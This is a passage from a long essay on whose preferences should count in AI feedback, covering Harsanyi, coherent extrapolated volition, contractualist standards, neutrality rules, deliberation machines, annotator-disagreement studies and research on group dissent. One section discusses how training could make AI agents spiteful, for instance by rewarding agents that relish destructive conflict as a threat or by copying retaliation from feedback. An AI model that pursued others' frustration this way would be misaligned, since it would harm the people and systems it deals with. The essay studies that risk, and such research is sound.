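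Harsanyi's argument supports excluding fewer preferences than he lists. He says that goodwill can't oblige us to help someone hurt a third person "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice". The woman's wish for safety or recognition is none of these, so his argument gives no reason to discard it. Applied consistently, it would exclude a wish to harm others for its own sake but keep grievances.

Somebody would still have to draw that line, and Harsanyi didn't say how. In a footnote he says that the philosopher Leonard Nelson tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson offered no clear criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion. In practice the developer would draw the line, or train a classifier to do it, and developers are not neutral. For example, the user who hoped that a chatbot company would burn to the ground for sharing conversations with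 advertisers was complaining about the people who would decide whether the complaint was malice.

The two possible mistakes also affect different people. Counting real malice endangers the people it targets, while discarding a grievance mistaken for malice silences someone who may already have been harmed. A cautious developer could reduce both risks by asking for reasons before excluding anything, and then excluding only the wish to harm, not the person or the rest of the complaint.

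### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to let people's own better judgment decide which wishes count. In a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system powerful enough to shape the whole future should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. One of his aims was to give people no reason to fight over whose values the system should serve.

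If a man hates his neighbours because he believes a false rumour about them, such a system would disregard his hatred, because it works out what he would want if he knew the truth. It would also disregard hatred he wishes he didn't feel, because it models the person he would like to be. But if he would still hate them after learning everything and thinking for a thousand years, nothing in the method excludes the hatred for being wicked.

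The requirement of coherence then limits it. The system acts only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Yudkowsky also wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. In his example, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. If people kept disagreeing, the system would therefore usually not act.

This only partly protects people from a hateful minority. The haters could not get the system to attack anyone, since most people would object, but if their hatred were strong and clear enough, they might stop the system from helping those they hate. If nearly everyone came to share the same hatred on reflection, the method would allow the system to act on it. Yudkowsky considered having a human judge inspect the result, who could veto it but not change it.

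Much depends on whether reflection softens hatred. It often should, since many hatreds rest on false beliefs. But some people approve of their own cruelty, and some believers are taught that doubt is a sin, so more thinking could make their hatred more consistent. Nobody knows how to compute what people would want after such reflection, so for now the proposal describes an ideal but no way to reach it. A developer can at most imitate a small part of this reflection, for example by giving annotators the relevant facts and asking them again.

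### How an AI system could become spiteful

Hostile feedback could also affect what an AI system itself pursues. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. They worry that spiteful systems would be readier to enter destructive conflicts, because the other side's losses would look to them like gains. They suggest four ways in which training could produce spite:

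- Spite can work as a threat. If others believe that an agent will fight at great cost to itself, they give in more often, so training may favour agents that enjoy fighting.
- Hurting rivals can raise an agent's score directly, as when developers keep whichever agent does best relative to the others.
- A system can infer spite from people's preferences or copy it from their behaviour, for example if the people it imitates often retaliate when they gain nothing by it.
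- Something harmless or useful in training can generalise badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat of an extreme punishment. If nobody ever defects, the punishment never happens, and training never corrects its harshness.

The third route runs through human feedback. Russell offers the reassurance that a machine can learn that someone is a sadist without becoming one, just as a robot in a vegetarian household can learn what its owners eat without adopting their diet. But his machine models each person's preferences separately, whereas RLHF usually merges everyone's judgments into one score. His reassurance no longer applies if cruel replies score well, because the model then learns to produce them.

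Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out feedback that could favour spite, telling the people who demonstrate behaviour what to avoid, and judging agents by how well they do in absolute terms. They present no experiments, and they think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm, partly because rivals might offer worse terms to a system they know to be forgiving.

Their definition classifies the survivor's case differently from ordinary morality. Under it, punishing someone to deter others is not spite, but wanting a wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake is. They cite a review of revenge research that found people often say they punish to deter, but fit the punishment to the offence and take revenge even on strangers they will never meet again. By this standard, much of the ordinary sense of justice is spiteful.

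A developer could accept the definition for machines without imposing it on people. There are good reasons not to build an AI system that wants anyone punished, but they don't justify removing the survivor's view from the record of what people value or refusing to help her with the letter. The system can learn that she wants a long prison sentence, and why, without wanting one itself.

### Agreeing on terms instead of adding up wishes

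Harsanyi, Dworkin and Russell start from a collection of preferences and ask which to add up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that starting point. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good general assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate these standards. They favour a contractualist approach, which judges rules by whether people with different aims could agree to them. They also object that developers confuse what an annotator would like, all things considered, with what the annotator thinks a particular norm requires.

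This removes the need to measure how much the man hates his sister. She could reasonably reject a standard under which assistants destroy people's belongings to please their relatives, and he can offer her no reason to accept it.

Seeking terms also makes the survivor's case easier. People who might one day face an accusation could accept a standard under which assistants help anyone put their case to a court that hears both sides, but they would not accept one under which assistants help arrange a beating. The test concerns what the survivor asks the assistant to do, so the developer can apply it without knowing how much of her motive is revenge. This seems to me the main advantage of the approach.

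The word "reasonably" is the weak point, because someone has to decide whose objections are reasonable and who is present at the negotiation, and a powerful party can bias both decisions in its own favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim to have settled such questions.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a measurable version of fair terms for answers on controversial topics, called "maximum equal approval." Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together.

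Suppose one side of a debate has 80% of the population and the other has 20%. One answer wins approval from 90% of the larger side and 40% of the smaller, and another wins approval from 65% of each. If everyone's approval counted equally, the first answer would win by 80% to 65%. Under Stray's rule the second wins, because a side's size doesn't matter. To approve of an answer, people only have to recognise their own view in it, not like it or agree with it, so a model could describe a hostile movement accurately without serving its aims.

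The rule has its own weaknesses. Someone must decide what counts as a side, and if members of one side refuse to approve any answer that treats their opponents fairly, no answer can do well. Stray accepts that the results won't always be ideal and defends the rule as a democratic default.

### Machines and companies that look for common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system could write statements that divided groups would endorse. They named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair discussion should let the better argument prevail.

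People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. One language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

The study had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements incorporated minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. The main findings also held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

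Critics have objected that the participants never talked to one another, so they could agree on a text without understanding each other. A 56% preference is also a modest lead, and people may have preferred the machine's statements partly because they were better written. The experiment provides little evidence about malice, because people who disagree about the voting age seldom want to hurt each other.

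In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave. They ranked possible replies to contentious prompts and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found broad agreement. It changed parts of the document where people disagreed with it, but OpenAI decided which changes to make and did not adopt every proposal. This process falls well short of the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

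### Whether agreement silences opposition

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would distrust all these procedures. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues against Habermas and Rawls that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who holds power at the time. In her view, presenting a consensus as the outcome of reason hides the exclusion and makes it harder to challenge. She also thinks politics needs passion, and that people without a legitimate outlet for their opposition may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies to destroy.

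A statement that both sides can accept may illustrate her point. Suppose tenants say their landlord is cheating them, and the landlord says they are ungrateful. A skilled mediator could write that both parties value a respectful relationship and want clearer communication. Everyone might approve, but this wording would favor the landlord, because it treats the accusation as a misunderstanding and the tenants still wouldn't get their money back.

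Defenders of fair terms can answer that agreeing on a procedure doesn't require agreeing on a conclusion. Stray's rule would let an answer include the tenants' full accusation, as long as it also included the landlord's reply. A developer can also keep objections to a standard on record, as courts do with dissenting opinions, and reopen the question later.

Mouffe's own view also allows this reply. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight over what liberty and equality require but accept each other's right to take part. This acceptance is itself a shared term, and it protects the wish to defeat an opponent but rules out the wish to destroy one. An assistant may help the tenants campaign against the landlord as angrily as they like, but it need not help them burn down his house.

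## How much annotator disagreement is error?

Deciding whose wishes should count assumes that annotators' votes reflect their wishes. Two papers on dissent (not anger) from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, seem to disagree about whether they do. Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many votes don't reflect any preference.

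### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of responses on which annotators chose different winners, ignoring pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, counting the samples that Nvidia had excluded. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

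The researchers read 100 contested examples from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset to check their agreement on the causes, which was moderate. Disagreement over one example can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
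| Task | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Helping or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
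| Errors | False or broken responses | 14% | 24% |

In a typical case, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split over whether a 356-word response or a 53-word response is better. In another, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other imitates the server's command prompt.

Neither side is wrong in these cases, but neither is defending a moral position. Much of the disagreement in both datasets concerns length and format. The pet example belongs to a type that the researchers found in 16% of contested examples from MultiPref and none from HelpSteer2. A developer can let each person ask for the length they like, so their dissent needn't lead to conflict, and nobody has to settle whose values should prevail.

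However, we can't use the table to estimate how often annotators make careless errors. Its last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. No row covers annotators who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading halfway. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher who reads a contested pair will usually find a sensible reason for the disagreement, even if one of the votes was careless.

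The number of contested pairs doesn't show how much disagreement is error either. Suppose that annotators all want the same thing, that every pair has a better response, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four annotators would then split on 34% of pairs, and three on 27%, through error alone. These figures are close to the 39% and 24% in the real data, though the example ignores ties and slight preferences.

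### Whether a model can see the disagreement coming

Stronger evidence that disagreement isn't all error comes from models that predict which pairs people will disagree about. Ordinary reward models are bad at this. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, and it gave its favoured response an average probability of 79.8% on contested pairs and 78.6% on pairs where annotators agreed. The average was 66% where most annotators had called a tie, so the model had learned to recognise responses of similar quality, but not responses that divide people. Language models acting as judges had the same weakness, and picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

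A distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores, was better at identifying contested pairs. The researchers compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model scored 0.46 and the distributional model scored 0.62. The two were equally good at predicting which response people preferred.

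If annotators disagreed only because of mistakes that were equally likely on every pair, no model could predict the disagreement from the text. The gain therefore suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the responses themselves. But 0.62 is not much better than guessing, and annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs, such as two long answers about number theory.

### Answers without opinions

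In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on those issues but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and a survey's results can change greatly when it offers "I don't know" as an option.

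Annotators are under similar pressure, since a rating task usually requires a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories:

| Category | What the annotator does | Example, with one annotator's scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
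| Constructed preference | Forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the response or misuses the scale | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be forming | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

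The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to language models and rated the replies. PRISM suits the purpose because it targets value-laden and controversial subjects, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

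The 57% is a share of the contradictions, not of all human feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases from a dataset with more than 68,000 ratings because the scores differed, and they don't report how often annotators scored a repeated response consistently. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The cases also offer little support for the paper's main concern, that people lack stable preferences on the value questions that matter most for AI. All 25 non-attitudes involved small talk, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, and the researchers classed none of those as non-attitudes. This is partly because they called an answer a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another, and such reasons are hard to find for a greeting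 like "Hello".

Some of the repeated ratings may have been made close together. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model at each turn. If the model produced the same text twice, the annotator would have seen both copies together. This would explain why one person thanked a model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned tips on investing money. Someone who sees two copies may rate one carefully and neglect the other, which is sloppy but different from lacking a stable opinion.

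### When similar prompts are different questions

Ghafouri and colleagues also make the much broader claim that annotators are routinely inconsistent. They paired prompts with similar meanings and counted how often an annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more. For the typical PRISM annotator, this happened on 56% of pairs.

But PRISM participants scored responses, and similar prompts often received different responses. Of the 136 PRISM pairs counted as inconsistent in the main analysis, only 65 had identical responses. When the researchers varied the required similarity between prompts from loosely related to identical, the rate of inconsistency stayed between 54% and 55%. If the measure were picking up unstable opinions, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. The flat rate suggests that the measure mostly records people giving different scores to different responses,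 which was their task in PRISM.

Their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), raises a similar problem. In it, 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency within a theme, such as child harm or privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

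A hypothetical annotator, Anna, gives every prompt about child safety a 90 and every prompt about office software a 10. Another, Ben, reads the details and gives the prompts on each theme scores ranging from 10 to 90. Anna's ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent, while Ben's is about 1, even though he might give exactly the same scores next week. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and extreme prompts, so a careful reader should often give very different scores within a theme.

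This affects how we should interpret the paper's most striking results. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments bias the data towards permissiveness. Another possibility is that people like Anna give high scores to innocent questions about serious subjects, and people like Ben don't.

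The researchers then tested how filtering would change the labels. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether the majority scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but their breakdown suggests 11%. Using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The reported figure appears to combine the two. They don't say how many labels would have flipped if they had dropped half the annotators at random. Also, 64% of the prompts were borderline by design, so small changes in the average could easily flip their labels.

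A better test used three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. On these, 71% of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the two versions' average scores also differed by 15 points, so annotators may have noticed a difference the researchers overlooked. The first version mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output.

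Filtering out annotators may also be the wrong remedy. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, and the ratio varied more between themes than between people. If we take the measure at face value, developers should rewrite questions before they dismiss annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

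Li and colleagues had interpreted the same PluriHarms ratings as evidence of diverse values, but their case is also incomplete. Annotators' personal characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of characteristics, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. But safety models predicted ratings better once the researchers adapted them to individual annotators. Adapting the models would not help if annotators differed only by chance, although some of the improvement could come from learning which annotators tend to use the top of the scale.

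### When more than one answer will do

Annotators may change their vote because they find more than one answer acceptable, not because they are careless or have no opinion. In the *Hidden Consensus* study, Chua and colleagues let Malaysian participants, who accepted at least two of the three answers in 70% of cases, accept as many as they liked. If a developer made such a person choose one answer, they might choose differently the following week while still finding both answers acceptable.

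A forced choice can also produce a winner when answers are tied. On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers tied for the most acceptances, so the majority label depended on how the researchers broke the tie. The first answer won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, even though participants accepted the second slightly more often, 220 times against 212. The tie-breaking rule may therefore explain much of the first answer's lead.

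Participants judged each answer only once, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted the same answers again. It still shows why a developer should offer a "both are fine" option before treating a changed vote as noise.

### Disagreeing with others and disagreeing with oneself

The two ICML papers measure different quantities, but they seem to contradict each other because both call their subject disagreement or inconsistency in preferences. Zhang and colleagues counted how often different people chose different responses, while Ghafouri and colleagues wanted to know how often one person would answer the same question differently, and both can be common in the same dataset.

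A little algebra makes the relationship exact. Suppose that a person would choose response A with probability p each time someone asked, and that p varies from person to person. Let m be the average of p, which is the expected share of votes for A. Two votes from different people differ with probability 2m(1 − m), and this splits into two parts:

2m(1 − m) = average of 2p(1 − p) + 2 × variance of p

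The first part is how often people would contradict themselves, and the second is how much people's leanings differ. The share of disagreement that comes from within people is therefore:

(1 − agreement with oneself) / (1 − agreement with others)

The Bradley-Terry model can't tell a wavering crowd from a firmly divided one if each person votes only once. The table compares the two with a third crowd that would also give A 70% of the votes:

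| Crowd | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Disagreement from within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 75% favour A and 25% favour B, but everyone picks the other response 10% of the time | 82% | 58% | 43% |

The last crowd is probably the most realistic. Everyone in it has a clear preference, but a slip rate of only 10% makes people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions and accounts for 43% of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues would then be right that people want different things, and so would Ghafouri and colleagues that single votes are unreliable.

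### What happens when people vote again

A few recent studies have asked people to repeat a judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had originally called one response much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

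This level of agreement is what we would expect if everyone had a real preference but voted for it only 80% of the time, since two votes would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). It therefore doesn't show that a third of the votes were empty. Some people may instead have had firm preferences while others guessed, and 75 comparisons are too few to tell. The strength of a preference does seem informative, since people were more likely to stand by a strong one, so the researchers trained and tested their model only on strong preferences.

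Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and found similar inconsistency within a single session. Participants both ranked and scored four models, and the two methods agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet when shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but the contrast is plausible, because someone can want honest, concise answers for years and still be unsure which of two particular answers is better.

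None of these studies provides both numbers the formula needs. The ten people who voted twice were judging replies to their own questions, so nobody else voted on the same pairs. We can't take the second number from another study either. Combining the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors with the 68% self-agreement here would imply that people agree with strangers more than with themselves, but the two groups were doing different tasks.

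### A design that would separate them

To separate the two kinds of variation, several people must each judge the same pairs twice. The developer should choose the pairs at random, because selecting pairs that people have already split on, or that someone has already changed their answer to, would exaggerate the variation. The second round should come days later, with the responses in the opposite order, so that people can't rely on memory or on a habit of picking the one on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used repeats like these for judgments of how similar two responses were. It also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattention, and annotators gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases.

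Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But each of the 10,000 items has only one annotator, so this design would measure how often people contradict themselves but not how often they disagree with each other. Having four annotators judge the same 250 items twice would measure both. This would take 1,750 extra ratings and cost $875, or 17.5% of the budget.

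Asking annotators to repeat a comparison still wouldn't show why they differ. An annotator whose vote changes may have slipped, found both responses acceptable or had no opinion, so the form should include the options "both are fine" and "I can't judge". Even a consistent vote may rest on a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two annotators rating helpfulness, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Each could rate consistently, and they would appear to have different values until someone asked what they thought the word meant.

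## Do dissent and conflict improve group judgment?

Two annotators who take "helpful" to mean different things would probably find out within minutes if they talked. For decades, psychologists have studied what happens when people who disagree talk. In some experiments, groups make better decisions when their members disagree beforehand. This seems to give developers another reason to keep dissent, because a dissenter might improve other people's judgments as well as adding their own. But workplace teams that report more conflict perform slightly worse on average, so developers need to know which finding applies to annotators.

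### A persistent minority

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested groups of four volunteers and two confederates, who secretly worked for the researchers. Everyone named the colours of 36 blue slides aloud, and the confederates called every slide green. According to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, the volunteers said green in 8.42% of their answers, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the confederates said green for only 24 of the slides, the volunteers said it in 1.25% of their answers.

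A consistent minority can therefore influence a majority, but here its influence made the group's answers worse. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, argue that people who disagree with a majority mostly wonder why they don't see what everyone else sees, whereas people who disagree with a minority first assume that it is wrong. If the minority persists, they look at the slide again to check whether the minority might be right. This "validation process" could improve judgment even when the minority is mistaken, because it makes people re-examine the evidence.

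Moscovici and Personnaz also claimed that a minority could change what people see. After looking at a blue slide, people see a yellow-orange afterimage on a white screen, and after a green slide they see a red-purple one. Volunteers who heard a supposed minority call a blue slide green reported afterimages closer to red-purple, but those who heard a supposed majority do so did not. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* reports five attempts to repeat this result. Afterimages drifted towards red-purple over the trials, and this drift and participants' suspicions together seem to explain the original finding. The milder claim that dissent makes people re-examine the evidence doesn't depend on this finding.

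### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Appointing a devil's advocate, someone asked to argue against the others, may help a group less than having a sincere dissenter. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it differed from the assigned position, or knew that it matched. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced.

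Surprisingly, the sincere dissenter outdid even an advocate who believed the assigned position. People may discount an argument if they know its author would have made it anyway. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a related experiment about how much compensation to award, in which the dissenter always made the same arguments and only the reason for the dissent varied. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

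Dissent still has some value when it is only a role. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews that found that groups made better decisions with devil's advocates, though the benefit may come from the structure the role gives a discussion.

Some developers now ask language models to play annotators with different backgrounds. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave several models the personas of different experts and compared their labels. Changing the model altered the labels more than changing the persona did. A panel of personas run on one model may therefore contain little real dissent.

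### Three people choosing a pilot

More ideas don't guarantee better decisions, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested decisions directly. They asked students, in groups of three, to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but the researchers divided the information so that no single member could easily tell:

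| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 4 strengths | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses |
| Split among the members | 6 weaknesses | 6 strengths |
| What one member could see | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| The complete file | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Each student privately named a favourite, and the researchers used these choices to form groups that agreed or disagreed. The members then talked, without their notes, until they reached a unanimous decision. They knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them had some information the others lacked. After technical problems with some of the videotapes, 135 groups remained:

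| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had the complete file | 19 | 100% |

The 26% is the most interesting figure because everyone in those groups started out wrong. A group with more opinions is usually more likely to include someone who is right, so it was unclear from earlier studies whether disagreement itself had helped. In these groups it seems to have helped, and it made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

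But the evidence for this effect is fairly thin. Only two of the 28 groups without dissent chose C. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was about 4%, just under the usual 5% limit. If one more of those groups had chosen C, the probability would have been about 11%. The benefit of having someone who preferred C is much better supported. However, the researchers couldn't assign these people entirely at random, and students who favoured C from the start may also have been better at the task.

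Even with an advocate for C, more than a third of the groups chose wrongly, while every group with the complete file chose correctly. If a developer already knows which facts matter, showing them to every annotator is better than hoping disagreement will reveal them.

### What the discussion added

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They also mentioned more of the available information (71% versus 54%) and repeated each item about twice as often. In one group without dissent, the members named their favourite, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any information.

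Disagreement also made the discussion less one-sided. People tend to repeat facts that everyone already knows and facts that support their own choice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured the second tendency on a scale where 0.5 means no bias and 1 means people repeat only supporting facts. Groups without dissent averaged 0.65 and groups with dissent 0.54. Since C's strengths were scattered among the members, they were more likely to mention them in a longer and fairer discussion. Once the researchers accounted for how much a group had talked about C, dissent had no further detectable effect. Longer discussion alone is probably not enough, because other experiments have made groups talk more without improving their decisions.

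Voting without discussion would rarely have produced the same result. In a preliminary test, 83 students each saw one member's share of the information, and 33% preferred B, 31% D, 25% A and 11% C. If three such people voted without talking, C would win a majority about 3% of the time. A larger group would be even less likely to choose C, because its votes would show more reliably that C was the least popular. A model that correctly predicted the whole spread of votes would still put C last. Keeping every dissenting vote, as opponents of filtering recommend, preserves what people thought before they talked, but not what they would have learned from each other.

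The experiment that introduced hidden profiles found no benefit from dissent. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four scattered information about several options. In some groups, everyone's information favoured the same wrong option. In others, it favoured one wrong option for two members and a different one for the other two. The groups given conflicting information chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the information often failed to produce the intended opinions. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the planned pattern of preferences, so there may have been too little real disagreement to detect an effect. Two opposing pairs may also argue differently from three individuals.

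That defence is reasonable, but a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers is harder to dismiss. Groups with a single dissenter chose correctly 5% of the time, compared with 0% for groups that agreed. The rate reached 50% only when all three members preferred different options. There were only three options, so one member of each of those groups was right from the start. Disagreement among people who are all wrong may therefore help only in some tasks.

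### Conflict in working teams

Research on working teams, which usually divides conflict into types, is less favourable. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, relationship conflict is personal friction, process conflict is disagreement about how to carry out the work, and status conflict is disagreement about rank within the team. Task conflict most resembles dissent, while anger is more likely to appear as relationship conflict.

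Three meta-analyses estimated the correlation between task conflict and performance: De Dreu and Weingart (2003), *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*; de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), *The paradox of intragroup conflict*; and Yuan, Yin and Sun, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*.

| Meta-analysis | Samples | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
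|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 25 | −0.23 | −0.26 to −0.20 |
| de Wit and colleagues | 95 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 211 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.04 |

A correlation of −0.09 is small. If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, about 47% of teams with above-average task conflict perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Yuan and colleagues found stronger negative correlations for relationship conflict (−0.28), process conflict (−0.33) and status conflict (−0.38). Under the same assumption, about 41% of teams with above-average relationship conflict perform above average.

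The link between conflict and performance also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict has a standard deviation of 0.30 across settings. If it follows a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four settings out of ten. The researchers disagree about which settings these are. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict was more harmful in complex work such as making decisions, while Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict was most harmful in routine production and service work.

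Part of the problem may be that disagreements about work turn into personal ones. The *Online Appendix* to the newest meta-analysis reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.79 between the types of conflict. The results of Yuan and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.07 between task conflict and performance when task and relationship conflict are unrelated, which is not reliably different from zero. When the two types of conflict have a correlation of 0.8, the implied correlation between task conflict and performance is about −0.25.

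Senior managers don't seem to benefit from disagreement either. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement about a company's strategy. They concluded that such disagreement damages relationships among top managers and disrupts their exchange of information. This is almost the opposite of the result in the pilot experiment, where disagreement led people to share more information.

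### Why the experiments and the workplace studies differ

The pilot experiment and the workplace studies measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded each person's opinion before the discussion and arranged who would disagree, while Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which team members reported how much conflict they had experienced. Suppose two teams start out equally divided, but one shares what its members know, settles the matter and does well, while the other argues for months and does badly. The first team may later report little conflict and the second a great deal, so a survey would link conflict with failure even though both teams began with the same amount of dissent.

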